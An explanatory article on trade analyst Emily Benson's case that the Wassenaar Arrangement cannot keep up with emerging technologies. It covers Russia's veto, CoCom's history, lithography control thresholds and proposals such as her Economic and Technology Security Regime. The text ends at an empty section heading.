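# Emily Benson's case for new export control arrangements beyond Wassenaar

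## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement, and who is Emily Benson?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on which weapons, and which civilian technologies with military uses, companies should need government permission to export. It began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. Emily Benson is a trade and technology analyst who directed a research project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She argues that Wassenaar cannot keep up with emerging technologies such as advanced chips and artificial intelligence, and that the United States and its allies need new arrangements of their own.

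### Why states control exports together

An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how out of a country. Governments publish control lists that describe these items and set technical thresholds, such as speed or precision. An exporter whose product meets an entry must apply for a licence. Tanks and missiles are easier to cover than dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar list, for instance, covers lasers of types common in car plants and shipyards.

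In *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), a study for the US Congress, Casey identified three practical aims behind American controls since the Second World War: to keep an item out of certain foreign hands, to keep American firms out of a particular trade, and to signal disapproval of a foreign government's actions. Allies matter most for the first aim, because if a firm in another country sells the same item, the buyer still gets it, perhaps later or at a higher price, and the exporter who obeyed the rule loses the order. By 1969 Congress had begun to require the president to consider whether goods were available elsewhere before restricting them and, if they were, to coordinate with allies. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023), William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official and a colleague of Benson's at CSIS, repeats a successor's comparison of unilateral controls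 to damming half the river.

Imposing export controls alone may also cost more, though the evidence is limited. Casey found few empirical studies of the overall cost of export controls. A 2000 literature survey estimated direct losses at 0.007 to 0.2 per cent of US GDP, excluding any effect on later growth. The best-known case is the space industry, where the US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build space industries that now sell worldwide. Some analysts dispute that finding.

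### CoCom, the Cold War predecessor

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. British and French officials took the initiative after learning of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, and by January 1950 nine governments had agreed on lists of goods they would all control. Membership later reached 17 countries, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members agreed that the controls were aimed at the Soviet Union, its allies in Eastern Europe, China and other communist states.

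CoCom had no treaty behind it and no formal means of enforcement. Each member wrote the agreed controls into its own law, and every member had to consent to any change to the lists. According to Casey, the rules were stricter for the most advanced goods. A government that wanted to allow such a sale to a communist country had to ask the others for a "general exception", and any one of them could refuse, so Washington alone could stop a French sale to Moscow. The United States asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes, and its partners noticed. Under CoCom's "no-undercut" rule, once one member had refused to license a product for a particular country, no other member could license the same sale.

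Secrecy helped hold the committee together. Washington disclosed CoCom's existence only in 1953, and the members never published its lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing members' national lists. Several European governments might have found a public arrangement impossible to defend at home. In return, each government learned what its neighbours were willing to withhold, and so had less reason to fear that a neighbour was quietly making the sales it had given up.

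Relations among CoCom's members were often bad. American officials repeatedly favoured a near-total embargo. The Europeans, who depended more on exports and on trade with the East, wanted to restrict only goods with a clear military purpose, and from the mid-1950s they mostly got their way. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Its members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ended on 31 March 1994.

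### What changed with Wassenaar

CoCom's former members kept applying its lists nationally while they negotiated a replacement. According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*, Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. The negotiators reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, the suburb of The Hague that gave the arrangement its name. In July 1996, 33 founding members approved its basic document, the Initial Elements. Nine more states have joined since, including India, Mexico and South Africa.

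The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, wherever they occur. Its controls are country-agnostic, meaning they apply to an item without naming a target country.

| | CoCom (1950–1994) | Wassenaar (since 1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At most 17, aligned with the United States | 42, including Russia |
| Target | The Soviet Union, its allies and China | None named |
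| Changes to the list | Consent of every member | Consent of every member |
| Licences | Any member could veto sales of the most advanced goods | Each state decides alone |
| A sale that another member has refused | Forbidden | Allowed, after consultation |
| Openness | Secret until 1953, lists never published | Lists public, deliberations confidential |

Wassenaar works by consensus, so any one member can block a change. CoCom, which existed to contain the Soviet Union, used the same rule for four decades, but its members were partners facing a common adversary. Wassenaar gives a veto to Russia, the Soviet Union's main successor, and Russia's use of that veto since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a large part of Benson's complaint.

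John Holum of the State Department told a Senate committee in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." Casey accepts the common description of Wassenaar as CoCom's successor only in the sense that it came afterward. Its design is closer to that of three regimes that developed alongside CoCom to stop the spread of particular weapons: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. All three aimed at broad membership and named no enemy. Wassenaar brings the total to four, so people who want a new body often call it a "fifth regime".

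### How an item gets onto the list and into law

The dual-use list has nine categories, which run from special materials through electronics, computers and telecommunications to aerospace. A separate munitions list has 22 main entries. To change a list, a member government proposes a new entry, a different technical threshold or a deletion. The Experts Group, the subsidiary body for list questions, reviews the proposals and prepares recommendations. The plenary, a meeting of all members normally held once a year in December, makes the decision. Preparing for the plenary takes months, so a government whose proposal fails or comes too late will usually have to wait another year.

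According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members at the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 updated or clarified control list entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year.

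The Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary decisions bind exporters only through national law, and its *Control Lists* warn that the date of entry into effect varies from state to state. Some states apply updates to the lists automatically. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that new entries apply at once in Israel, which is not a member, because its export control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated". In other countries, an addition has no force until the government amends a schedule to the law.

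In the European Union, the European Commission does this by amending a single list, Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) makes that list directly binding in every member state. The Commission announced the update reflecting the 2025 regime decisions on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters from the customs software company AEB. That was 351 days after the plenary closed. An item that a government had proposed early in 2025 would therefore have taken nearly two years to reach European law, even with no objections at any stage.

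That timetable is normal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six updates of the list between September 2021 and December 2025, most of them adopted in September or October and published two or three months later. Recent updates have also included items from outside the consensus process. The 2025 version contained controls that EU governments supported but the regimes could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The European Commission (2025) attributed the difficulty in reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour.

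The American equivalent is the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, maintains the list and can add items that Wassenaar does not cover. BIS can also be slow to adopt controls that Wassenaar members have agreed. Members agreed controls on intrusion software, code that breaks into computers and phones, in December 2013, and BIS published its own rule almost eight years later, in October 2021. The delay was only partly procedural. Critics had warned that the controls would catch tools and information that security specialists need to defend networks, and Wassenaar members revised the entry in December 2017.

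Once an entry on the common list is in national law, exporters need a licence to sell the item abroad, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one. Members report arms transfers every six months, along with sales and refusals of certain dual-use items to destinations outside the arrangement. A government that wants to approve a sale another member has refused need only consult that member first.

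### Who is outside

Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Neither are China, Singapore or Malaysia, which also have substantial chip industries. Members include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, where the main makers of chip manufacturing equipment are based, and South Korea, the leading producer of memory chips.

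A government can copy the lists without being a member. Casey notes that many non-members do so to meet a United Nations obligation to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But a non-member has no vote on what goes into the lists and does not have to report to the members. The United States approached Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands directly when it sought partners for the October 7 controls, its 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

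### Emily Benson

Before joining CSIS, Benson spent several years at an international law firm that worked on sanctions and export controls, then managed transatlantic legislative relations at a European foundation, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Emily Benson*. At CSIS she was a senior fellow with the Scholl Chair in International Business and directed the *Project on Trade and Technology*, which studies export controls, investment screening and technology alliances. She has also been a senior adviser in a Commerce Department unit concerned with geopolitical risk in critical supply chains, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Emily Benson*. By October 2025 she was a non-resident senior associate at CSIS and head of strategy at Minerva Technology Futures, where she advised clients on geopolitical risks to trade and investment in advanced technology.

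Most of the relevant writing has co-authors. It is also easy to confuse with the work of two other export control analysts who share Benson's first name: Emily Weinstein, who wrote "CoCom's Daughter" (2022) with the lawyer Kevin Wolf, and Emily Kilcrease. Benson's own main texts and statements since January 2023 are these:

- **Early 2023:** CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, with Margot Putnam, on why a regime "built for the hardware age" struggles with software, data and AI.
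- **2023:** the proposal for an Economic and Technology Security Regime (ETSR), a new allied body, with Catharine Mouradian.
- **5 April 2024:** *Evaluating Chip Overcapacity and the Transatlantic Trade Tool Kit*, with Mouradian and Pau Alvarez-Aragones.
- **15 May 2024:** *NATO and Economic Security*, with Alvarez-Aragones.
- **9 July 2024:** *Toward a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, with Mouradian and Andrea Leonard Palazzi.
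- **27 October 2025:** Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025), an interview with a French think tank, in which Benson describes a growing absence of consensus about what is worth controlling at all.

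## Why does Benson think Wassenaar cannot control emerging technologies?

Benson gives four reasons. Russia can block any change to the Wassenaar lists. The members designed those lists for hardware, but much of the important emerging technology is software and data. Wassenaar cannot target a control at one country, which in practice means China. Many members also base their own law on the common list, so failure to update it limits what they can do alone. These arguments come from two 2023 texts, the CSIS paper on intangible goods, written with Putnam, and an essay written with Mouradian in Allen's collection *The Post-October 7 World*.

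### The Russian veto

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States led a coalition of governments that cut off advanced technology exports to Russia. Putnam and Benson write that Russia then stepped up its obstruction inside Wassenaar. In March 2023, Benson and Gregory Allen, who directed AI governance work at CSIS, went further. They wrote in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that Russia had made clear it would veto any proposed reform of the control list. By September, Benson and Mouradian wrote that Russia was "essentially halting new additions to the control list".

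### A list for the hardware age

Putnam and Benson point out that Wassenaar's control list at first covered software mainly where it was directly related to a controlled machine. Later entries also cover other software, such as intrusion software and programs for designing chips. Putnam and Benson read the chip-design entry as a step towards controlling intangible things in their own right.

Artificial intelligence shows why Putnam and Benson think such steps fall short. They divide an AI system into a physical part, the chips, and intangible parts, which include software and databases. They call software "measured" because one can point to the specific program that a machine runs, and they call the databases that a system analyses or produces "unmeasured". Governments have less control over software than over chips, and less still over databases. Customs officers can inspect a crate of processors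 at a border, but not a program or data set that leaves the country over the internet.

Open-source systems are the hardest to control. A government can deny a product to others if it controls a chokepoint, a stage of production that only a few firms or countries can carry out, such as making the most advanced chips. Open-source AI, by contrast, draws on information that is decentralised and often already public. Once a developer has posted code for anyone to download, there is no exporter to apply for a licence, and refusing one would not stop others from getting the code.

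Cloud computing falls in between. A customer abroad can use a chip without receiving it, and Benson and Mouradian thought in 2023 that Chinese companies were probably reaching controlled chips this way. But a graphics processor can run only so much work at once, so a cloud provider's capacity still depends on its hardware. Putnam and Benson take this as a reason to keep measuring and controlling hardware. They object that chip thresholds cover only one layer of an AI system, but they do not suggest that the thresholds have stopped working. They also mention that the multilateral list at the time did not cover AI systems that find security vulnerabilities.

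Any new body would face much of the same difficulty. American export law already treats a blueprint sent by email the same as one sent by post, so the legal category is not the main obstacle in the United States. The First Amendment may be a larger one, because American courts treated source code as protected speech in the Bernstein cases. Putnam and Benson insist that governments can still design effective controls for open-source AI, but they leave the design to a later paper. Until someone supplies it, the lack of a chokepoint is an argument against export controls on open-source AI in general more than against Wassenaar in particular.

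### A list that names no country

Benson and Mouradian write that Wassenaar's neutrality "cripples" it while China pursues civil-military fusion, a policy of using civilian industry for military purposes. They argue that if any Chinese company may pass technology to the armed forces, a system that treats all destinations alike is poorly suited to the threat.

This complaint is weaker than it looks, because each member decides its own licences and may refuse for China what it grants for Canada. Allen and Benson rely on this freedom when they explain how the Dutch government could refuse licences for China by default. The Dutch had already stopped licensing exports of the most advanced lithography machines to China in 2019. Wonho Yeon, a South Korean economist writing in Allen's collection, even describes the United States as using Wassenaar to contain China by adding chip technologies to the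 arrangement's list, which formally targets no country.

Wassenaar lacks CoCom's means of making its members refuse exports together. Neutrality between destination countries is also partly the allies' choice. When Japan and the Netherlands wrote their own chip equipment controls outside Wassenaar in 2023, neither singled out particular countries. Benson and Mouradian attribute this to World Trade Organization rules against discrimination and fear of Chinese retaliation, reasons unrelated to Russia or Wassenaar's founding documents.

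### National laws that rest on the list

Benson and Mouradian compare the Wassenaar list to a constitution for its members' export controls. Most members align their national lists with it, which can make it "difficult, if not impossible" for them to control anything else. The United States is less constrained because American law allows BIS to add its own items.

The Dutch government had few ways to control exports outside Wassenaar. Sebastiaan Bennink, a Dutch trade lawyer, told Allen and Benson that it had three possible legal bases for controlling a dual-use export: the Wassenaar list, European Union regulations and an act of the Dutch parliament. New EU-wide controls of the kind it needed would have required unanimity among member states, and the governing coalition had only a thin majority in parliament. EU law also allows a member state to require a licence for an unlisted item that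 may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to the missiles that carry them. Allen and Benson suggest that American officials stressed the link between advanced chips and China's nuclear weapons programme partly to remind the Dutch that they could use this provision.

Within months, three EU governments had adopted national lists, according to the European Studies Unit, University of Liège's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes* (2024), a synopsis of a meeting of export control specialists. Spain adopted controls on quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) on 31 May 2023. The Netherlands followed on 23 June with controls on chipmaking machines, and Lithuania on 28 June with controls on aircraft engines, machinery and electronic devices. "Impossible" was therefore too strong, at least inside the EU, though "difficult" was fair.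 The specialists warned that when members act alone, one country's controls could undercut another's, because goods move between EU countries without border checks.

Because so many national systems legally depend on Wassenaar, a frozen list is harmful. But Putnam and Benson write that this dependence would also make moving away from Wassenaar altogether "immensely complex", which is a reason to keep the list.

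### A worked example: which chipmaking machines need a licence?

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned plate. A finer pattern fits more transistors on a chip. Allen and Benson show how the wording of one Wassenaar entry left an important class of these machines off the list.

In early 2023 a lithography machine needed a licence if it met either of two tests. Its light source had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), or it could print a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less. The usual formula for that feature size is:

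minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. K is a constant for how much detail the rest of the process can extract from the optics, and its Wassenaar value is generally given as 0.35. An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. With 193 nm light, the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, so the machine fails the size test by 5 nm. It also fails the wavelength test, because the wavelength must be below 193 nm. An extreme ultraviolet machine, with 13.5 nm light, meets both tests easily.

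The immersion machine would need a licence if K were set at any value below about 0.315. The United States appears to have changed K to 0.25 in its own version of the entry in October 2023, which is the theoretical limit for printing a dense pattern in a single exposure. The table applies both values to typical machines.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size, K = 0.35 | Feature size, K = 0.25 |
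|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |

Setting K, a constant in a technical note, to 0.25 puts the 45 nm limit between dry and immersion machines, where Allen and Benson expected the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to draw the line. But changing the American list does not change the Dutch one, and ASML, the leading maker of these machines, is Dutch. Wassenaar would have needed Russia's agreement to change the constant for every member.

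The formula has another weakness. It assumes a single exposure, but a chipmaker can print the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, a technique called multiple patterning, and so produce features finer than the machine's rated limit. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that this brought immersion machines, dry machines and even some older types below 45 nm. Allen and Benson replied that making advanced chips competitively with nothing but legacy equipment would be extremely difficult in practice. Immersion machines, at least, turned out to be good enough for a significant advance. In Allen's collection, Yeon cites a July 2022 analysis by the firm TechInsights, which reported that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced chips of the "7 nm" generation using multiple patterning and no extreme ultraviolet equipment. (The figure is a label for a generation of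 chips, not a measured feature size.)

### How much has Russia actually blocked?

Wassenaar's members keep their votes confidential, so outsiders have to infer most vetoes from which items never get added to the control list. Putnam and Benson cautiously report an argument that the 2022 plenary "likely" showed Russia's ability to block new controls.

Later evidence is more specific. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2023 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that Russia blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. Their source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, who wanted a new regime and so had a reason to stress the old one's failures. They also cite the Dutch trade minister, who said only that Russia might block a proposal on chipmaking equipment. The firmest statement is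 in the 2026 edition of SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which attributes the failure of several proposed additions in 2025 directly to a Russian veto. SIPRI is not a party to the dispute, and its account matches the European Commission's explanation for the controls that the EU adopted on its own that year. It is now well established that Russia blocks proposals, although the number it has blocked is not public.

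In December 2021, before it invaded Ukraine, Russia let through a control of the kind Benson wants. Wassenaar's members agreed to cover software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced type in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Putnam and Benson call the change modest and say it is unclear why Russia did not object. One possible reason is that the coalition had not yet imposed the sanctions that gave Russia a motive to retaliate. If so, consensus with Russia was workable until the war. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Wassenaar's design rules out controls on emerging technology.

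The published results since then do not show a complete freeze. The table draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the matching statements for *2023 Outcomes* (2023), *2024 Outcomes* (2024) and 2025. For 2021, it uses an American rule and a report in the trade journal *The Export Practitioner* (2022).

| Year | New controls | Other changes |
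|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Chip-design software; gallium oxide and diamond for high-power chips; an engine technology called pressure gain combustion | Looser rules on some silicon fluids and metalworking |
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updates on high-performance computers, lasers and satellite navigation jammers |
| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Updates on high-performance electronics; clarifications on sonar and encryption |
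| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Clarification on coated wafers for chipmaking |
| 2025 | None in the chair's statement | Updates on lasers and cameras; deletion of some obsolete entries |

Wassenaar's members adopted new controls at three consecutive plenaries after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two of those meetings came after Allen and Benson wrote that Russia would veto any reform, and the 2023 plenary came two months after Benson and Mouradian described additions as essentially halted. Both statements were too sweeping, but the narrower claim that members struggle to agree on emerging technologies holds up better. Most of the additions concern aerospace, naval engineering and materials, while the members failed to agree on quantum technologies and on machines for making the most advanced chips. According to Brockmann and Héau, the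 members reached no agreement in 2023 on key emerging technologies they had been discussing for years.

Russia only partly explains that failure. Governments submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, in its account of that year, judged that those on quantum technology and additive manufacturing would probably need more time whatever the political situation. Additive manufacturing partly supports that judgment, since the members agreed on the metal powders two years later. A threshold for a young technology can also be out of date before the members agree on it. The specialists at the University of Liège meeting likewise treated Russian obstruction as one cause among several, and pointed to unfinished technical discussions on quantum computing.

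The technical explanation has become less convincing with time. According to SIPRI, by 2025 a growing number of states and the EU were adopting controls on items that Wassenaar had discussed but could not approve. They had evidently solved enough of the drafting problem to write these controls into their own law, so the remaining obstacle to controlling those items through Wassenaar was the veto.

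Some delay occurs after the members have agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated four of the 2021 decisions as urgent and brought them into American law in August 2022 through its *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies*. The others followed in its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, which appeared on 24 February 2023, 14 months after the vote, a delay in which Russia had no part.

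### What would remain if Russia left?

If Russia were no longer a member and nothing else changed, the controls that it alone opposes could pass, probably including some on quantum technology and chipmaking equipment. That would deal with the most urgent of Benson's complaints. But the 41 remaining governments would still disagree about China, and each would still have a veto, which it could use to block a proposal that hurt its exporters.

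Russia's departure from Wassenaar would leave the gap in software and data almost unchanged. It would not create a chokepoint for open-source AI or settle how far American free speech law protects source code. It also would not allow Wassenaar to name China as a target, since that would require changing the arrangement's purpose, and the Japanese and Dutch governments have preferred neutral rules even when acting on their own.

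Members would also still depend legally on the list, but this would do less harm because it limits them only while the list fails to keep up. If additions resumed, that dependence would bring each new control into dozens of national systems, and some countries outside the arrangement would copy it. In Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat called the lists a "public good" and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A smaller group of allies would have to build that reach from scratch.

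## What would Benson build instead?

In 2023 Benson and Mouradian proposed an Economic and Technology Security Regime (ETSR), a single body in which allies would coordinate export controls, investment screening and other trade tools. Members would also work together on supply chain problems and industrial strategy, meaning the subsidies and other support governments give industries they want at home. In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, they weighed five main options before choosing this design, and they concede that "conspicuous drawbacks" leave no clear best choice. CSIS's summary of the proposal does not list the five options or specify members and voting rules.

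### Why put restrictions and incentives in one body?

An export control stops a sale, but a rival can get the same technology by buying the company that makes it. Governments use investment screening to review such purchases, and some also restrict their own investors' funding of sensitive industries abroad. In *Export Controls and Human Rights*, Benson and Mouradian recommend using both export controls and investment restrictions against digital surveillance, and write that these measures cannot succeed without durable international cooperation. They acknowledge that the United States cannot easily stop Chinese companies from using or selling surveillance technology made in China.

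In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kilcrease (2022) had already proposed a joint investment and export control regime to succeed Wassenaar, run by a "tight group" of like-minded allies. The ETSR adds supply chains and industrial strategy. Benson and Mouradian justify the wider scope by citing growing geopolitical and economic risk, the reorganisation of global supply chains and the spread of new technologies.

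Supply chains matter to export controls because China can retaliate. It supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and it has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals in response to American controls, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review* on the lessons of CoCom. Fear of retaliation discourages other governments from joining American controls. A country with a second source of gallium has less to fear, so if allies worked together on supplies, they could find it easier to agree on controls.

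Incentives can also help to found a regime. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis, who directed the think tank's technology programme, recalls that Wassenaar was part of a larger effort to engage Russia after the Cold War. Cooperation in space, for example, brought Russia income and kept its engineers from working for Iran or China. Lewis thinks any new regime would need a similar "positive agenda", perhaps including shared intelligence or joint work on emerging technologies.

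### Wassenaar minus one

The most modest alternative to the ETSR is to continue Wassenaar's work without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". The members could expel Russia or bypass it.

Expelling Russia from Wassenaar looks impossible. The arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, as a Commerce Department official acknowledged in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes*, and removing Russia would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch, in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, see no prospect of Russia leaving voluntarily, since membership gives it international status and a veto over proposals that could harm its interests. Reinsch also expects other members to oppose an expulsion, so the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four".

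Going around Russia avoids both problems, because nobody has to vote on Russia's membership. The other governments keep discussing proposals in Wassenaar's Experts Group, and when Russia blocks one, those that support it put it into their own law. In 2024 EU ministers reviewed a European Commission proposal for a legal framework that would let member states do this. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mainly German engineering companies, also wanted Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did. In 2025 the EU showed that the method works by adopting controls outside the consensus process.

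This is the easiest way to end the Russian veto, and it keeps Wassenaar's secretariat, list and technical experts. It does not settle the remaining members' disagreement over China. It also leads to differing national rules unless members agree on timing and wording. Junusova and Reinsch report that business groups were already complaining about this in 2024, and that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU was worried about smaller companies trying to follow conflicting rules.

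### Wolf and Weinstein's new regime

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein published a more detailed plan for a new body in 2022, the year before the ETSR. They wanted to keep the four existing regimes and add a fifth for a core group of "techno-democracies". The fifth regime would handle controls that served a traditional purpose Russia and its allies were obstructing, or that dealt with problems outside the old regimes' mandates. Their examples of such problems were China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, fragile supply chains, human rights abuses and the military use of civilian technology.

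Wolf and Weinstein expected an attempt to do all this at once to fail, so they proposed to build the regime in stages:

1. Willing allies would sign a common document recording the controls they had already imposed on Russia.
2. They would agree a charter for choosing further items, buyers and uses to control.
3. They would prove that the body worked by quickly adopting one new set of controls, most likely on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes.

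Each member would need the legal power to control items that the old regimes do not list, and to apply those controls to particular countries. It would also have to pay for more licensing and technical staff. In return, members would remove many of the export control barriers to trade among themselves, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial controls, which cover goods made abroad. The United States had already exempted partners this way when it coordinated controls on Russia. In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, Wolf and Weinstein call the need for an additional regime urgent and write that the allied response to the invasion of Ukraine created the opportunity for one.

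Wolf and Weinstein, like Benson and Mouradian in their ETSR proposal, want a single body with a wide purpose, but they leave investment controls and industrial support mostly for later study. They also insist that their regime should not become a tool of protectionism. Protectionism would be harder to keep out of the ETSR, where the same governments would decide what to withhold from China and which of their own industries to support. A Dutch official might reasonably wonder whether an American proposal to control a machine was meant to slow the Chinese army or to help an American competitor.

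### One regime or several small ones?

Reinsch prefers a series of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and limited to the few countries that make it. He argues that they would be easier to create and run, because a handful of producers can agree more readily than 42 governments and can still include every important supplier. The American arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment is the usual model.

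Mini-regimes suit machines that only a few firms can build. Reinsch warns that other technologies may have more producers, which would make a united front harder to form. Open-source AI, which has no chokepoint, is the extreme case. A country that makes several of these technologies would also have to join several groups, and it could not easily trade a concession on quantum computers for a gain on chips unless the groups negotiated together.

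Benson's position changed during 2023. In the paper on intangible goods, Putnam and Benson left open whether one new regime would be better than several. They thought a deal on chip equipment would create a "de facto mini export control regime" and show that others were possible, but said it was unclear whether such arrangements were the best way to supplement Wassenaar. Benson and Mouradian later committed to one overall framework, the ETSR, which could still include specialist groups.

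CSIS's *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, the last of three reports, ends by proposing a "Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies" that combines the two designs. According to *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one umbrella body would set common rules and help members avoid duplicating each other's subsidies. Separate mini-regimes under it would handle export controls, each made up of countries with a significant part in the technology it covers. Benson helped write the first report in the series, Reinsch, Benson and colleagues (2023), *Optimizing Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, but the umbrella plan is separate from the ETSR.

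| Proposal | What members would coordinate | Who would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar minus one | The existing lists, plus items that Russia blocks | Wassenaar members willing to act without Russia |
| Kilcrease | Export controls and investment rules | A tight group of like-minded allies |
| Wolf and Weinstein | Export controls, including on particular countries and users | A core group of techno-democracies |
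| Reinsch | Export controls on one technology per group | The countries that produce it |
| Benson and Mouradian (ETSR) | Export controls, investment screening, supply chains and industrial strategy | Allies |
| CSIS umbrella regime | Common rules and subsidies together, export controls by technology | The United States and partners, with producers in each small group |

The umbrella plan seems the most practical of the broad designs. Subsidies and mineral supplies concern many countries, including some that make no advanced chips, while a control on lithography machines needs only the countries that build them or their key parts. Handling these issues separately would let a small group adopt a control without waiting for every ally to settle its industrial policy.

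### How would members vote?

If a new body kept Wassenaar's consensus rule, one reluctant ally could block its decisions, as Russia blocks Wassenaar's. Putnam and Benson report that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, suggested a new regime might not need consensus. But majority voting would mean asking governments that lost a vote to restrict their own companies' exports. Lewis doubts that countries would sign a binding agreement or give Washington the kind of veto it had in CoCom.

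Lewis prefers the model of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which works through political agreement, shared norms and common lists. It began with only a few members, all of which made the relevant technologies and shared political principles. A small membership would do more to prevent deadlock than a new voting rule, at least at first. Wolf and Weinstein, like CSIS's summary of the ETSR, leave the exact list of founding members open, although how often members agreed would depend largely on who was on it.

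### Do national laws depend too much on Wassenaar?

Junusova and Reinsch warn that dissolving Wassenaar could undermine the many national laws that rest on its list. This objection is much weaker against adding a second body, since governments can keep the old list and put new items in a supplementary one.

In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy and Norway, among others, adopted or expanded controls on emerging technologies. Japan described its own measures as a way to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". These governments evidently had or found the legal means to control particular items. Controls on particular countries may take more work. Wolf and Weinstein noted in 2022 that most allies had the legal power to impose them only on Russia and Belarus, and the allies' legislatures usually move slowly.

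### Would Europeans join a body aimed at China?

Junusova and Reinsch report that European experts see explicitly targeting China as a provocation that could damage trade and investment. Lewis similarly advises American negotiators to start with China's theft of intellectual property, unfair trade practices and economic coercion, which also harm European companies. He considers preserving American technological dominance a poor opening argument because Europeans don't share that concern.

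One possible way around the difficulty is Wolf and Weinstein's proposed first control, a rule on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes, which would cover China and Russia without naming either. Members could also keep neutral lists and refuse licences for China case by case, as the Dutch government has done. Either method gives up some of CoCom's strength, because a government that disliked a control could still apply it loosely. *Multilateral export controls*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, proposes a milder European version that would keep the existing regimes, improve coordination among like-minded suppliers and do more to win the support of non-members.

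In the October 2025 interview with Institut Montaigne, Benson advised Europe to consider whether a country-agnostic approach was still right, and to base major decisions on China on checked facts and data. By then the American position had also become an obstacle. Benson said the US government preferred one-on-one talks, where it could extract larger concessions, to long multilateral negotiations.

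### Is the ETSR's mandate too broad?

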